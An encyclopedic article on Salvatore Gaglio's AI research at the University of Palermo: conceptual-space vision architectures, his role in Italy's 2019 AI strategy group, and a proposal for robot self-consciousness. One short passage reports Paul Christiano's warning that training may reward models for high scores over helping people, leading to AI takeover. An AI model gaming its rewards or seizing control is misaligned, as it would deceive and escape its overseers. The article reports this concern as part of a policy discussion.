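# Salvatore Gaglio: career and research in artificial intelligence at the University of Palermo

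## Career, posts and public service

Salvatore Gaglio is an Italian computer engineer and emeritus professor at the University of Palermo, in Sicily. He has published on artificial intelligence since 1984, on subjects including expert systems for cancer treatment, robot vision and wireless sensor networks. His most distinctive work is a proposal for a robot with a form of self-consciousness, published in two papers in 2007 and 2008. He wrote both with the roboticist Antonio Chella, and the second also with the philosopher Marcello Frixione. Gaglio and his colleagues offered a design based on methods they had already developed for robot perception, whereas much of the writing on machine consciousness is about whether it is possible or how anyone could tell.

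The proposal is a small part of Gaglio's output. By May 2024, his author page on dblp, a public index of computer science publications, listed 56 journal articles, 151 conference papers, seven book chapters, one authored book and three edited volumes. Two of those 218 titles contain the word "self-consciousness".

### Symbols and neural networks

When Gaglio began to publish, AI researchers disagreed about what form knowledge should take inside a machine. In symbolic AI, a programmer writes knowledge down as explicit statements, and the program draws conclusions by applying rules to them. A medical expert system might hold hundreds of rules that link symptoms to diagnoses. A semantic network stores concepts as nodes joined by labelled links such as "is a kind of". A program given "a canary is a kind of bird" and "birds have wings" can then infer that canaries have wings. People can read such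 a system and check its reasoning, but nothing in it connects the label "canary" to a camera image of a canary.

Neural networks learn from examples. Many simple units pass numbers to one another through weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right output for most of the examples. The approach had been out of favour until the mid-1980s, when researchers showed that a method called backpropagation could train networks with several layers. Networks coped well with noisy images and sounds. But what a network had learned was spread across its weights (researchers called this "subsymbolic" knowledge), and in the 1980s nobody had a good way to make a network reason through a chain of steps or explain an answer. Each approach was good at roughly what the other was bad at, and by the end of the decade some researchers, including Gaglio, were trying to combine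 them.

### First papers, and a link with Genoa

The earliest papers are on symbolic artificial intelligence. In 1984 Gaglio, Giuseppe Marino and Renato Zaccaria wrote about running logic programs, which consist of logical statements, on unconventional computers. These included the dataflow machine, which carries out each instruction as soon as its inputs are ready. In 1985 Gaglio and Riccardo Minciardi published a paper in an IEEE journal on building expert systems for situations with more than one decision-maker.

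Gaglio began publishing with Frixione and Giuseppe Spinelli in 1988. Their first joint papers discuss whether a semantic network of general concepts such as "city" also needs a concept for the individual that a proper name like "Palermo" picks out. In 1989 the three presented *Symbols and Subsymbols for Representing Knowledge* at IJCAI, the main international AI conference, and in 1992 they published a book on semantic networks.

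Over the same years Gaglio worked on vision with Edoardo Ardizzone and Filippo Sorbello, and this work began to use neural methods. A 1991 paper with Chella as a fourth author analysed motion using a "novelty filter", a kind of associative memory that passes on only what is new in its input. At the European AI conference of 1992, Gaglio, Ardizzone, Chella and Franco Callari proposed a neural-network approach to mapping geometric knowledge onto symbolic knowledge. Judging by the titles in dblp, Gaglio had already encountered by 1992 the problem behind the later robot work, which is how to get from shapes in an image to concepts in a program.

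How Gaglio came to the field is harder to document, because his public profiles at Palermo and at Italy's National Research Council (CNR), the country's main public research body, give no degree, place of study or year of first appointment. Some evidence comes from the University of Genoa, whose repository page *Gaglio, Salvatore* lists 16 titles, half of them on cancer treatment or cell growth. They include two expert systems, NEWCHEM for disseminated cancer and BREASTCAN for therapy after breast surgery. Several others describe qualitative models, which track whether a quantity rises or falls without calculating exact values.

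Universities set up such repositories for their own researchers' work, so the page suggests a working tie with Genoa, either Gaglio's own or that of his co-authors. It gives no dates or post. The subjects match papers that Gaglio published with Claudio Nicolini and Carmelina Ruggiero between 1988 and 1991, which suggests that the tie was active in those years. Ardizzone and Sorbello also co-wrote the 1988 paper in that series, on cell growth, so the medical modelling and the vision research shared people from early on, if not methods.

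### Palermo and the CNR

At Palermo, Gaglio taught the first-degree course in fundamentals of programming and the master's course in artificial intelligence, both in computer engineering, according to ICAR-CNR's *Salvatore Gaglio*, a profile on the site of the CNR's Institute for High Performance Computing and Networking (ICAR). He also coordinated the doctorate in Engineering of Technological Innovation. The profile gives no dates, but Gaglio probably coordinated the doctorate in 2014 or later. His colleague Giuseppe Lo Re sat on its teaching board from 2014, after two years on the board of a programme with a different name (Lo Re, 2025, *Curriculum dell'attivita' scientifica e didattica del Prof. Giuseppe Lo Re*).

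Gaglio's ICAR profile lists him as "Full Professor", while the University of Palermo's *Salvatore Gaglio* page lists him as "Emeritus Professor", an honorary title for retired professors. The ICAR profile is most likely out of date, since the university would know his current title. A June 2019 news report, Live Sicilia's *Intelligenza artificiale Workshop di Icar e Cnr* (2019), still describes him as a full professor, so the change came after that.

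Gaglio seems to have continued research after retiring. The index lists two papers from 2024 on detecting or classifying breast cancer in medical images. An undated department sheet, University of Palermo's *Laboratorio di Intelligenza Artificiale*, also names Gaglio as the laboratory's scientific head. The laboratory's main subject is ambient intelligence, which uses sensors and software to recognise what people are doing in a place and respond. The sheet also mentions research on the security of AI systems and federated learning, a way for many devices to train a shared model without handing over their raw data. Google researchers introduced the term "federated learning" in 2016, so the sheet must be later than that. It lists ten PC workstations as the main equipment. It is unclear whether Gaglio still runs the laboratory as an emeritus professor.

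The link with the CNR was through CERE, its centre for the study of computer networks, housed in the university's computing centre. Giuseppe Lo Re, a computer networks specialist who has written dozens of papers with Gaglio, joined CERE in 1992. CERE later became part of ICAR, which has branches in Palermo, Naples and Cosenza. Lo Re ran the networks laboratory there from 2000 to 2004 before moving to a university post.

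Gaglio is documented at ICAR as an associate from the university. ICAR-CNR lists the shared research themes as the conceptual side of knowledge representation (the study of how a program can store facts and concepts so that it can reason with them), human-machine interaction and deep learning methods. It places him in its group on cognitive systems for robotics. Its profile of him mentions no directorship of CERE or the Palermo branch. The branch's current head is Alfonso Urso, according to a 2026 CNR decree. Urso has been a co-author of Gaglio's since 2004.

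Lo Re lists an unsuccessful application to the 2015 round of Italy's national research funding, for a project on planning smart electricity grids. Michela Milano was to coordinate the project, and Gaglio was to lead a research unit. Reviewers rated the proposal positively, but it was not funded. Four years later, Milano and Gaglio both served on the ministry's expert group.

Gaglio's ICAR profile lists him as a member of the IEEE (the large engineering society), the Association for Computing Machinery, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and the National Academy of Sciences, Arts and Letters of Palermo. The first three are open to almost anyone in the field who pays the dues.

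### The Italian AI association

Gaglio's ties with the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence (AIxIA) go back nearly to its start. According to its *About us* page, AIxIA was founded in 1988 and held its first congress in Trento in 1989. The second congress took place in Palermo on 29–31 October 1991, and Gaglio edited its proceedings for Springer with Ardizzone and Sorbello.

Symbolic work still made up a large part of that volume, as dblp's contents list for AI*IA 1991 shows. Of the 38 full papers, 18 were listed under knowledge representation and five under perception and robotics. One of those five described a neural system for reconstructing three-dimensional shapes from images. Another, by Ardizzone, Callari, Chella and Frixione, proposed an "associative link" from geometric to symbolic representations. Gaglio's two main partners in his later robot work were therefore already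 writing together in a book he was editing.

The index lists at least one paper by Gaglio at each of the ten AIxIA congresses from Florence in 1995 to Turin in 2013, including the second Palermo congress in 2011. The association's page does not list him among its former presidents or among the members whose international awards it records. The page is some years old (its list of congresses stops at 2018) and does not cover the board, so it does not show whether he ever served on it.

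His other editing was also tied to Palermo. In 2008 he co-edited the proceedings of the Italian database researchers' symposium, held in Mondello, a seaside suburb of the city. In 2014 he and Lo Re edited a Springer volume on creating a formal vocabulary of concepts for the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects with sensors and network connections.

### The 2019 expert group

Gaglio's best-documented public service came late in his career. In December 2018 the European Commission issued a coordinated plan on AI and invited member states to draw up national strategies by mid-2019. Italy's Ministry of Economic Development (MISE) chose 30 experts to propose Italy's strategy, planning to take ten each from business, research and civil society. The final list includes Gaglio, Milano, the roboticist Giorgio Metta, the computer vision researchers Barbara Caputo and Rita Cucchiara, the theologian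 Paolo Benanti and the trade unionist Marco Bentivogli. It also includes Giuseppe Attardi, who had a short paper in the 1991 Palermo proceedings.

The group met six times between January and May 2019. It divided into subgroups on ethics and law, research and technology, the data economy, training and skills, and public administration. Ministry staff helped with logistics and content. In July the group delivered MISE's 106-page *Proposte per una strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2019). According to its introduction, the text is the work of independent experts alone and does not bind the Italian government.

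The experts wanted Italy to stand for "AI for good", and they coined the word "RenAIssance" for a revival in which technology extends human abilities and serves sustainable development. They said no other country had put sustainable development at the centre of its AI plan. The first part of their programme, on people, covered education, consumer protection, disinformation and work. The second dealt with a trustworthy and competitive economy, with the public sector leading the way in adopting AI. The third covered energy, the environment and social inclusion. A steering body across ministries would run the programme. The group also urged Italy to back a French and Canadian proposal for an intergovernmental panel on AI.

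Machine learning needs large amounts of labelled data, and the big online platforms held most of it. The experts thought it would be a mistake to give up for that reason, because most of the data that learning systems would use did not yet exist. They proposed that public bodies produce and label data and open it to small firms. They also saw an opportunity for Italian industry in embedded AI, which runs on the device that collects the data instead of in a distant data centre.

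Two passages are close to Gaglio's own research. One is the case for embedded AI, since he had been publishing for years on programs for small sensor devices. The other is the point that AI includes not only machine learning but also knowledge representation, automated reasoning and planning. The experts valued the last three because they allow systems that people can inspect and verify, and that can explain their decisions. This view may reflect the symbolic tradition of the 1980s, but nothing in the document can be attributed to Gaglio personally, because 30 people put their names to it, several of the others also worked in AI research, and it does not identify who drafted what.

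On risks, the experts separated deliberate misuse from harm that nobody intends. Under misuse they put cyberattacks, violations of basic rights and disinformation that adapts to each reader. They added a less familiar case, in which pricing algorithms collude and the companies behind them blame the software. They gave more room to unintended harm. Their main example was American: a system that learns from past criminal records will deny parole to Black prisoners more readily, because those records already reflect unequal treatment. They also described:

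- trading algorithms that set each other off and crash a market;
- firms that replace workers to cut costs even when quality gets worse;
- pilots and doctors who lose skills to automation;
- the electricity that supercomputers and data centres consume.

The phrase "existential risk" does appear, but for the surveillance society and the environmental emergency.

The experts called the term "artificial intelligence" probably misleading, because current applications showed nothing like human intelligence in ability or awareness and were not conscious. In an endnote, they treated consciousness of this kind as a feature of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human abilities, and set AGI aside as beyond the technological horizon. This was a decision about scope more than a finding, since they gave no test for consciousness and no reason why it should arrive together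 with general ability. Gaglio's own proposal of a decade earlier starts from a robot's perception of its inner states and does not depend on AGI.

The same chapter dismisses, in one sentence, "alarmism and apocalyptic syndromes", including scenarios in which machines take over from humans and rule the planet. It gives no argument beyond the remarks about consciousness and AGI. A few pages later, though, the experts worry that people may rely so heavily on an automatic system that they cannot take over quickly when it goes out of control, and they cite a recent Ethiopian Airlines disaster.

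Some leading researchers take the larger scenario seriously. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, has publicly warned of an AI takeover. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, which does not depend on machines being conscious.

In May 2026 the prime minister's office, the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, issued a decree appointing a committee of 13 to prepare Italy's national strategy for 2026–2028. The decree refers to a strategy for 2024–2026 and to a 2025 law that requires the strategy to be approved again at least every two years. The committee includes Benanti and Caputo from the 2019 group, but not Gaglio.

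Gaglio spoke publicly about the strategy before the 2019 document was published. On 18 June 2019 he opened a panel at ICAR's annual workshop in Sant'Alessio Siculo, on Sicily's east coast. The other speakers included Marco Gori, a former AIxIA president, and Brian Scassellati of Yale, who talked about robots as teachers. Live Sicilia reported that Gaglio discussed the strategic initiatives that would shape Italian research in the coming years. The article does not quote him, and it mentions neither AI risk nor machine consciousness. The evidence for his views on machine consciousness is in the technical papers.

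## Linking robot perception to concepts: the work with Frixione and Chella

Gaglio's proposal for robot self-consciousness grew out of a narrower problem: how to connect the symbols in a robot's program to what its camera picks up. He worked on this with Marcello Frixione and Antonio Chella for more than a decade. The bibliography dblp lists eleven papers by the three alone between 1995 and 2008, including two of about forty pages each in *Artificial Intelligence*, one of the field's main journals.

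### How the collaboration began

Gaglio had worked with Frixione and with Chella separately. He, Frixione and Giuseppe Spinelli studied semantic networks, where proper names were a problem because a list of Palermo's properties might also fit another city. Their paper on symbols and subsymbols is the first in the *Proceedings of the Eleventh International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1989), under the heading "Foundations". Their 1992 book is subtitled "in search of the elusive link".

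In early work on vision in 1989, Gaglio, Edoardo Ardizzone and Filippo Sorbello described scenes with superquadrics, a family of solids that includes boxes, spheres and cylinders, each defined by a few numbers. They represented concepts in KL-ONE, a language for semantic networks, and used fuzzy set theory, which allows degrees of membership, to express how closely an object resembled a prototype. Chella joined this line of work in 1991. *Integrating Subsymbolic and Symbolic Processing in Artificial Vision* (Ardizzone, Chella and colleagues, 1992) was the first article that Chella, Frixione and Gaglio wrote together. Judging by their earlier papers, Frixione brought the theory of concepts, Chella brought neural methods for vision, and Gaglio had experience of both.

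### Where a symbol gets its meaning

Gaglio wrote in *Performance Aspects In A Complex Cognitive Architecture For Artificial Vision* (1995) that symbols in classical symbolic systems relate to abstract entities. A logician gives "hammer" a meaning by stipulating the set of things the word stands for, but a robot has only an array of pixels and no one to tell it which of them belong to the set. In *Towards a conceptual representation of actions* (1999), Frixione, Chella and Gaglio argued that a robot's symbols cannot plausibly get their meaning from outside the system and must get it through the robot's own perception.

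A robot that plans to pick up a hammer needs to know where the handle is, so the group wanted more than a classifier that outputs the word "hammer" whenever one is in view.

Gaglio, Frixione and Chella linked the pixels to the logic through a third kind of representation, the conceptual space, which they took from the Swedish philosopher and cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors. A conceptual space is a geometric space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, pitch or weight. Each object is a point in the space, and the distance between two points measures how dissimilar the objects are. Gärdenfors proposed that everyday categories, the ones children learn first, correspond to convex regions. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points lies entirely within it. For instance, if two shades both count as red, so does every shade between them.

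The resulting architecture has three layers, which the group called areas. The subconceptual area processes sensor data, the conceptual area holds the geometric space, and the linguistic area holds descriptions in logic.

### From image to logical description

The group set out the full design in *A Cognitive Architecture for Artificial Vision* (1997). Chella, Frixione and Gaglio restated the method in *Conceptual Spaces for Computer Vision Representations* (2001), using a hammer as the example.

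The first step turns the image into solids. Low-level vision programs find edges and textures, and further programs fit superquadrics to what they find. For a superquadric centred at the origin, a single formula shows whether a point lies inside it:

F = ((x/a1)^(2/e2) + (y/a2)^(2/e2))^(e2/e1) + (z/a3)^(2/e1)

Here x, y and z are the point's coordinates, taken as positive. The numbers a1, a2 and a3 are the solid's half-lengths along its three axes, and e1 and e2 control how rounded it is. F is below 1 inside the solid, 1 on its surface and above 1 outside.

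When a1 = a2 = a3 = 1, the point (0.9, 0.9, 0) can be inside or outside the solid, depending on e1 and e2. If e1 = e2 = 1, the solid is a sphere and the formula reduces to x² + y² + z², so F is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62 and the point is outside. If e1 = e2 = 0.1, the powers rise from 2 to 20 and the solid is nearly a cube. Since 0.9 to the power of 20 is about 0.12, F is about 0.24, and the point is inside, near one of the cube's edges. If e1 = 0.1 and e2 = 1, the solid is close to a cylinder. Changing e1 and e2 therefore gives a good range of simple shapes, and a fitting program can adjust them, along with the size and position, until the measured surface points all give values close to 1.

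The second step represents each solid as a point in the conceptual space. The group called this point a "knoxel", by analogy with "pixel". A knoxel consists of eleven numbers: three lengths, the two roundness exponents, three coordinates for the centre and three angles for the orientation. The distance between two knoxels is a weighted sum of their differences in shape and placement. Two identical boxes at opposite ends of a room therefore count as the same if placement has zero weight, but are far apart if its weight is high.

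Concepts such as "box" and "cylinder" are then regions of the space. Chella and colleagues reported that in practical cases a single-layer perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks, could tell boxes, cylinders and spheres apart. Because such a network can only draw flat boundaries, they concluded that the concepts were convex, as Gärdenfors's theory requires. The result does not quite establish this. The flat boundaries produce convex regions, but the examples need not fill them, so the true set of boxes could still have gaps or dents. Chella and colleagues cited the 1992 article for the perceptron result and gave no error rates.

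The third step turns points into logical assertions. The system represents a hammer as a pair of knoxels, one for the handle and one for the head, and the concept "hammer" as a pair of regions. Once it finds a suitable pair of knoxels, it can assert in the linguistic area that an object is a hammer and identify its handle and head. An older theory, recognition by components, also built objects out of simple solids, but it usually needed a separate list of how the parts relate. Knoxels already contain position and orientation, and these values imply how the head and handle relate.

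The last step runs in the opposite direction. The system has a focus of attention, which Chella and colleagues compared to a spot of light scanning the scene, so it does not compare every part of the scene with every stored object. Two mechanisms steer this focus. The linguistic mode uses stored knowledge. If the system finds something that could be a handle, it hypothesises a hammer and searches the region of the space where the head should be. The associative mode uses past experience. After several scenes with a hammer next to a box, finding a hammer leads the system to look for a box. The group implemented both modes with a Hopfield network, a neural network that settles into stored patterns, and added time delays so that one pattern leads to the next.

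If a scene contains 20 solids and the object has five parts, there are 1,860,480 ways to assign a different solid to each part. If the system uses each part it finds to decide what to look for next, and makes no mistakes, it needs at most 90 comparisons (20 + 19 + 18 + 17 + 16).

### Motion, actions and anchoring

A static scene gives a robot little to act on, and in the late 1990s the group began studying moving scenes. In *Understanding dynamic scenes*, Chella, Frixione and Gaglio (2000) observed that computer vision researchers estimated shapes and motion while AI researchers built expressive logics for events and actions, and that nothing connected the two.

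The group let a point stand for a simple motion as well as a shape. A forearm rising steadily is represented by one point, which stays in place as long as the forearm keeps rising in the same way. The scene at a given moment is the set of points present. When the forearm stops, its point jumps to another place in the space, and the system treats that change as an action.

This fits well with the situation calculus, a logic from the 1960s in which the world is in one situation until an action takes it to the next. In *Symbolic and conceptual representation of dynamic scenes* (2001), Gaglio, Chella and Frixione matched a situation in the logic to a set of points in the space, and an action to a change from one set to another. A planner's statements about actions then have a geometric meaning that the vision system can check.

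The remaining difficulty was keeping track of the same object over time. A planner might send a robot to object b1, described only as a tall green gas bottle. The robot has to find the bottle, follow it as the view changes, and recognise it again after someone walks in front of it. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, named this task anchoring and split it into finding, tracking and reacquiring. They said nobody had studied it systematically, although every robot that reasons with symbols has to do it somehow. Anchoring is also a practical version of the 1988 question about proper names, since "b1" names one individual but a description may fit several.

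In *Anchoring symbols to conceptual spaces*, Chella, Frixione and Gaglio (2003) applied the group's method to this problem, again using the situation calculus as the logic. A second 2003 item by the three, *Conceptual Spaces for Anchoring*, is a three-page review of Gärdenfors's book, according to the University of Genoa's record (Frixione, 2003). Geometry helps with anchoring because an object whose properties change traces a path through the space. If the object is hidden behind something, the system can extend the path and look for the object where the path leads. Chella and Frixione developed this idea in 2004 with Coradeschi and Saffiotti, without Gaglio.

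The group tried its methods on several set-ups. In *An architecture for autonomous agents exploiting conceptual representations* (1998), a robot had to build a description of its surroundings. The 2000 paper used a vision system to observe people moving and interacting. Chella, Gaglio and Pirrone (2001) ran experiments on an RWI-B12, a mobile research robot, with neural networks linking its symbols to the conceptual level. The 2003 paper used a camera to monitor a robotic finger. The abstracts of these papers give no success rates and no comparison with a rival method. The papers are evidence that the parts can work together on a real machine, but much weaker evidence that the method beats the alternatives. Other researchers did notice the work, and the university's repository lists 70 Scopus citations for the 2000 paper and 44 for the 2003 paper.

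### Who chooses the dimensions

The researchers chose the eleven numbers used as axes and supplied the stored knowledge that a hammer has a head and a handle. This is in tension with the claim that a robot's symbols should not get their meaning from outside, since perception determines only which region a given point falls in. In the work's defense, the axes describe solid geometry in general and nobody designed them around hammers, so the researchers supplied much less than a full set of definitions, though the solution is still partial.

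Chella and colleagues listed choosing the dimensions and defining distance as related open problems. Distance is hard to define even for a box. A box 2 long and 1 wide can also be described as 1 long and 2 wide, turned through a right angle. The two descriptions give knoxels that differ in three of the eleven numbers, so the distance formula treats them as different objects. Someone could fix this case by devising a rule about which side to list first.

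*Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces* (2026), which applies the theory to chess strategies, still describes the choice of dimensions as a challenge. The choice is hardest for abstract concepts, because no sensor measures them. Even the dimensions for shape are not settled, and *Shape space as a conceptual space* (2025) makes a new proposal.

A more radical criticism is that no fixed set of dimensions is enough. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) argues that open-ended intelligence changes the space in which it will later search. *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* (2025) examines when and why a system should add a new dimension. The Palermo vision system could learn new associations between objects, but it represented every shape with the same eleven dimensions.

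### Beyond simple shapes

Superquadrics suit objects such as hammers, chairs and boxes better than a crumpled coat or a tree, where the number of solids needed grows quickly and the boundaries between parts become unclear. Gaglio returned to the technique in 2013 with Ignazio Infantino, Filippo Vella and Gioacchino Martino, in *Fast Volumetric Reconstruction of Human Body through Superquadrics*. They used readings from a Microsoft Kinect, an inexpensive depth camera, to model a human body with superquadrics and follow its movements in real time. This shows that superquadrics can represent a jointed, moving object. Because the parts of a human body are known in advance, it does not show that a system could work out the parts of something unfamiliar.

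### Learned representations

Neural networks now do much of what the group designed its middle layer to do. They learn their dimensions from data and handle coats and trees as easily as boxes. *Interpretation as Linear Transformation* (2025) points to research showing that transformers, the networks behind current language models, encode meaning in vector-space structures. *Counterfactual Basis Extension* describes renewed support for high-dimensional vectors as a model of human concepts, because they capture degrees of similarity and ways of combining concepts that are hard to get from symbols alone. Gärdenfors's basic idea that similarity is distance has therefore held up well, although the networks do not use hand-picked axes.

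The theory's defenders care most about those axes. In *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (2017), Lieto, Chella and Frixione, who thank Gaglio for discussions, criticised word embeddings, which place words as points in a space according to the words that appear near them in large collections of text. They objected that the dimensions of such a space are essentially meaningless, whereas those of a conceptual space correspond to real qualities. The group had made a similar point in 2001 about Shimon Edelman's "chorus of prototypes", which describes an object only by its distances from stored examples.

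Their broader complaint was that neural networks are opaque, which matters in medicine, for example, where a doctor needs to know why a program reached a diagnosis. They proposed using conceptual spaces to design more transparent networks, in which the units of a layer would stand for prototypes or recognisable qualities. They reported no experiment testing this on a large network. They also doubted that networks could plan, reason or carry skills from one field to another. Progress since then has made those doubts outdated, but the complaint about opacity is still a fair one.

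Lieto and colleagues also argued against relying on logic alone, using the example of Pina, a zebra with polka dots instead of stripes. Pina is an excellent example of a polka-dot zebra, scoring say 0.97 out of 1, but a poor example of a zebra, scoring 0.2. In fuzzy logic, the score for "zebra and polka-dotted" can never exceed the score for "zebra", so it could be at most 0.2. In a conceptual space, the combined concept is the overlap between two regions, and Pina can be near the middle of the overlap while being far from the middle of either region. The argument works against logics that treat typicality as a degree of truth, and it explains why the group wanted geometry as well as symbols. However, it requires a "zebra" region wide enough to include spotted animals, and the theory leaves open who sets the region's boundary.

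They criticized earlier attempts to combine symbols with networks, calling the integration "usually ad hoc". They cited the group's own 1998 robot architecture there, but it is unclear whether they meant it as an example of the fault or as an earlier source for the criticism.

Gaglio's own later work on concepts moved towards neural networks over five workshop papers, published between 2013 and 2018 with Agnese Augello, Gianluigi Oliveri and Giovanni Pilato. The first, *Acting on Conceptual Spaces in Cognitive Agents*, still bases an agent's concepts on Gärdenfors's framework. The 2016 paper is *On Representing Concepts in High-dimensional Linear Spaces*, and the 2018 paper is *Concepts, Proto-Concepts and Shades of Reasoning in Neural Networks*. Judging by the titles, by 2018 Gaglio was looking for concepts in the networks themselves. In the hammer system, networks had sorted points into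 regions and directed attention, but the concepts belonged to a space that people had designed.

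## The proposal for robot self-consciousness

The Palermo architecture gave a robot a geometric record of the shapes and movements around it. Chella and Gaglio (2007), in *A Cognitive Approach to Robot Self-Consciousness*, proposed that the robot should also perceive this record. They called a robot's immediate perception of the outer world first-order perception, and its perception of its own inner world over time higher-order perception. In their account, self-consciousness is based on higher-order perception. They presented the idea at a symposium on AI and consciousness in November 2007. *A cognitive architecture for robot self-consciousness* (Chella, Frixione and Gaglio, 2008) developed it in the journal *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*.

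The slides from the 2007 talk list questions that such a robot should be able to answer. They come from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, and include "What am I doing?", whether the robot ever performed a given action and when, and what a given belief depends on. A robot could answer all of these from records of its own activity, and none of them is about what anything feels like.

### From first-order to second-order points

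In the first-order space, each point (a knoxel) stands for a shape and its simple motion. The system treats each number that describes the shape as a function of time and uses Fourier analysis to break it into waves of different frequencies. Each axis of the static space then becomes a group of axes, one per frequency. An object at rest has only constant values, with zero on all the wave axes.

The robot's own body is already in this space as one more moving shape, so the robot knows where it is. However, it does not yet represent itself as something that perceives.

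A second-order point at time t describes the agent's conceptual space as it was slightly earlier, at time t − δ. In the 2008 version, Chella and colleagues made each such point correspond to a "self-reflective agent", which could be the robot itself, a person or another robot capable of introspection. The two descriptions are consistent if a point represents an agent by describing what that agent perceived a moment ago. The delay avoids a regress, because a complete picture of the robot's current state would have to include the picture itself, a picture of that picture, and so on.

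Repeating the step produces a third-order point that describes an earlier second-order space. In the linguistic area, the architecture's logical layer, "meta-predicates" describe the higher-order points. These are statements about the robot perceiving itself and its own actions. Chella and Gaglio expected geometry to handle questions about situations, actions, goals and plans, and left the more abstract kinds of introspection mainly to logic.

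### A robot that represents itself seeing an obstacle

*In Search of Computational Correlates of Artificial Qualia* (Chella and Gaglio, 2009) describes the first-order part of a case in which an obstacle, such as an armchair, blocks a robot's path. The conceptual space holds one point, ka, for the obstacle and another, kb, for the moving robot. The logical layer represents this situation as Blocked_path(bl1). When the robot goes round the obstacle, the layer records an action, Avoid(av1), with the blocked path as its precondition and a free path as its effect.

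Everything described so far concerns the outer world. The 2007 scheme adds a second-order point representing the robot as it was a moment ago, when ka and kb were in its space. The logical layer can then hold a statement such as Perceived(robot, bl1, t1) (the notation is illustrative), which means that the robot perceived a blocked path at time t1.

The extra statement is most useful when the robot was wrong. If the "armchair" was only a shadow, it is false that the path was blocked, but still true that the robot perceived a blocked path, which explains why it turned. A robot with only first-order statements could delete the false one, but could not then explain its own behaviour.

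The robot can copy its own earlier state, but representing what another agent sees is harder. It has to infer what a museum visitor sees, for example, from the visitor's position and direction of gaze. Something must also mark one of the second-order points as the robot's own. A name would not be enough, since a robot could know what "robot 1" sees without knowing that it is robot 1. A causal mark is more promising, because only the robot's own point gets its content directly from the robot's memory.

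### What ran on a robot, and what did not

The 2007 slides show only first-order examples of the system at work. In one, the system identifies a hammer, a ball and a mouse, and in another it recognises that a person is seizing an object. Chella and Gaglio offered the second-order part as a theoretical proposal. The abstract of the 2008 paper calls the model "effective" but gives no test result.

The Palermo group's museum guide, CiceRobot, came closer to a working inner model. Chella, Frixione and Gaglio had written about its "planning by imagination" for a 2005 symposium on machine consciousness held by AISB, a British AI society. *A Cognitive Robot Architecture Based on 3D Simulator of Robot and Environment*, by Chella and Macaluso, reported it in operation at the archaeological museum in Agrigento. The robot compares its sensor readings with those a simulator predicts.

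Chella and Gaglio explained the procedure in 2009. The system generates a cloud of possible positions for the robot and draws the scene the camera should see from each one. It compares the vertical edges in each drawing with those in the real image and keeps the positions that match best. Once it has a match, it can assert that there is an armchair in front and a column on the left. The system also tags each point as perceived or imagined, so the same space can hold a goal or a danger to avoid.

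They concluded that a robot with this "artificial phenomenology" performs complex tasks better than an "unconscious" reactive robot. The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. One test compared the system with a robot that relied on odometry alone, estimating its position from its own movement. Odometry errors build up, so almost any method that corrects them with a camera should do better, and the result has no particular bearing on consciousness.

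Other Palermo work moved towards self-perception. Chella, Cossentino and Seidita wrote in *Towards a Methodology for Designing Artificial Conscious Robotic Systems* (2009) that several such perception loops running together would realise robot self-consciousness, but that the existing architecture did not suit a fully dynamic environment. A robot guide in the university's Botanical Garden ran an architecture built on higher-order perception, but this is not evidence that the second-order points of 2007 improved any robot's performance.

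In 2009 the authors said that computing limits restricted real-time reconstruction and matching to simplified scenes with a few slow-moving objects. The 2007 slides list this as an open problem, along with storing higher-order spaces from the beginning of the robot's life.

A rough calculation illustrates the second difficulty. If a scene has 20 shapes, each described by 44 numbers (eleven parameters with four frequency components each), and the robot stores ten snapshots a second at four bytes per number, it records about 3 gigabytes a day, which was manageable even in 2007. But if every new snapshot contains a full copy of all the earlier ones, the first day takes about 1.3 million gigabytes. Storing a pointer to the previous snapshot avoids this duplication, but the robot still has to find what matters in a very long record. Chella and colleagues suggested in 2008 that future robots should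 summarise their past experiences. Researchers are still working on the general problem, and *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025) is a systematic review of it.

### Higher-order theories in philosophy

Philosophers had already proposed similar theories. David Rosenthal holds that a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought about being in that state. A driver who steers round a familiar bend while thinking of something else perceives the bend, but has no such thought about perceiving it. For William Lycan, what makes a mental state conscious is an inner sense, a set of attention mechanisms that scan the person's mental states.

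The Palermo proposal is closer to Lycan's theory than to Rosenthal's, because the second-order points are perceptual and exist before any sentence describes them, although the meta-predicates are more like Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts. Rosenthal and Lycan wanted to explain what makes a state conscious at all, while Chella and Gaglio wanted a robot that could reflect on itself. These aims are different because a person can be conscious without being very self-conscious, for example when absorbed in a film.

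Alvin Goldman raised a well-known objection to theories of this kind. Perceiving a rock does not make the rock conscious, so it is unclear why perceiving a mental state should make that state conscious. The usual answer is that mental states differ from rocks in some relevant way, but this answer is hard to give for the Palermo robot without saying what makes its first-order points mental states. Lycan gave up the higher-order perception theory in 2014, when he and Wesley Sauret argued that attention to a mental state could make it conscious without a further representation of it.

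### A self-model without feeling

The main objection to reading the proposal as an account of experience is that a machine could have every point and predicate in the design and still feel nothing. A spreadsheet with a change history also records its earlier states. The philosopher Jenann Ismael set out the general argument that however much detail one adds to a description of a brain or body, it seems to leave out what a person knows of their mental life from the inside. The problem was familiar at the 2007 symposium, whose programme includes talks called "Must Machines be Zombies?" and "First, Scale Up to the Robotic Turing Test, Then Worry About Feeling" (AAAI, 2007).

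The best reply open to Chella and Gaglio is that the objection would also rule out feeling in people. One could describe a human brain neuron by neuron without mentioning feeling, yet people do feel, so a description that leaves feeling out is no evidence that the system lacks it. I think this reply answers the objection, but it gives no reason to think that the robot feels anything, and it applies equally well to the spreadsheet.

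*AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024), by other researchers, goes further with a similar structure. It describes a theoretical machine whose model of the world contains sketches of outer things, such as a red rose, and inner ones, such as a thought or a feeling of pleasure. According to the paper's theory, this model becomes the world that the machine consciously "sees".

The 2007 slides and the 2008 abstract define self-consciousness by what the robot perceives. They do not mention felt experience or moral status.

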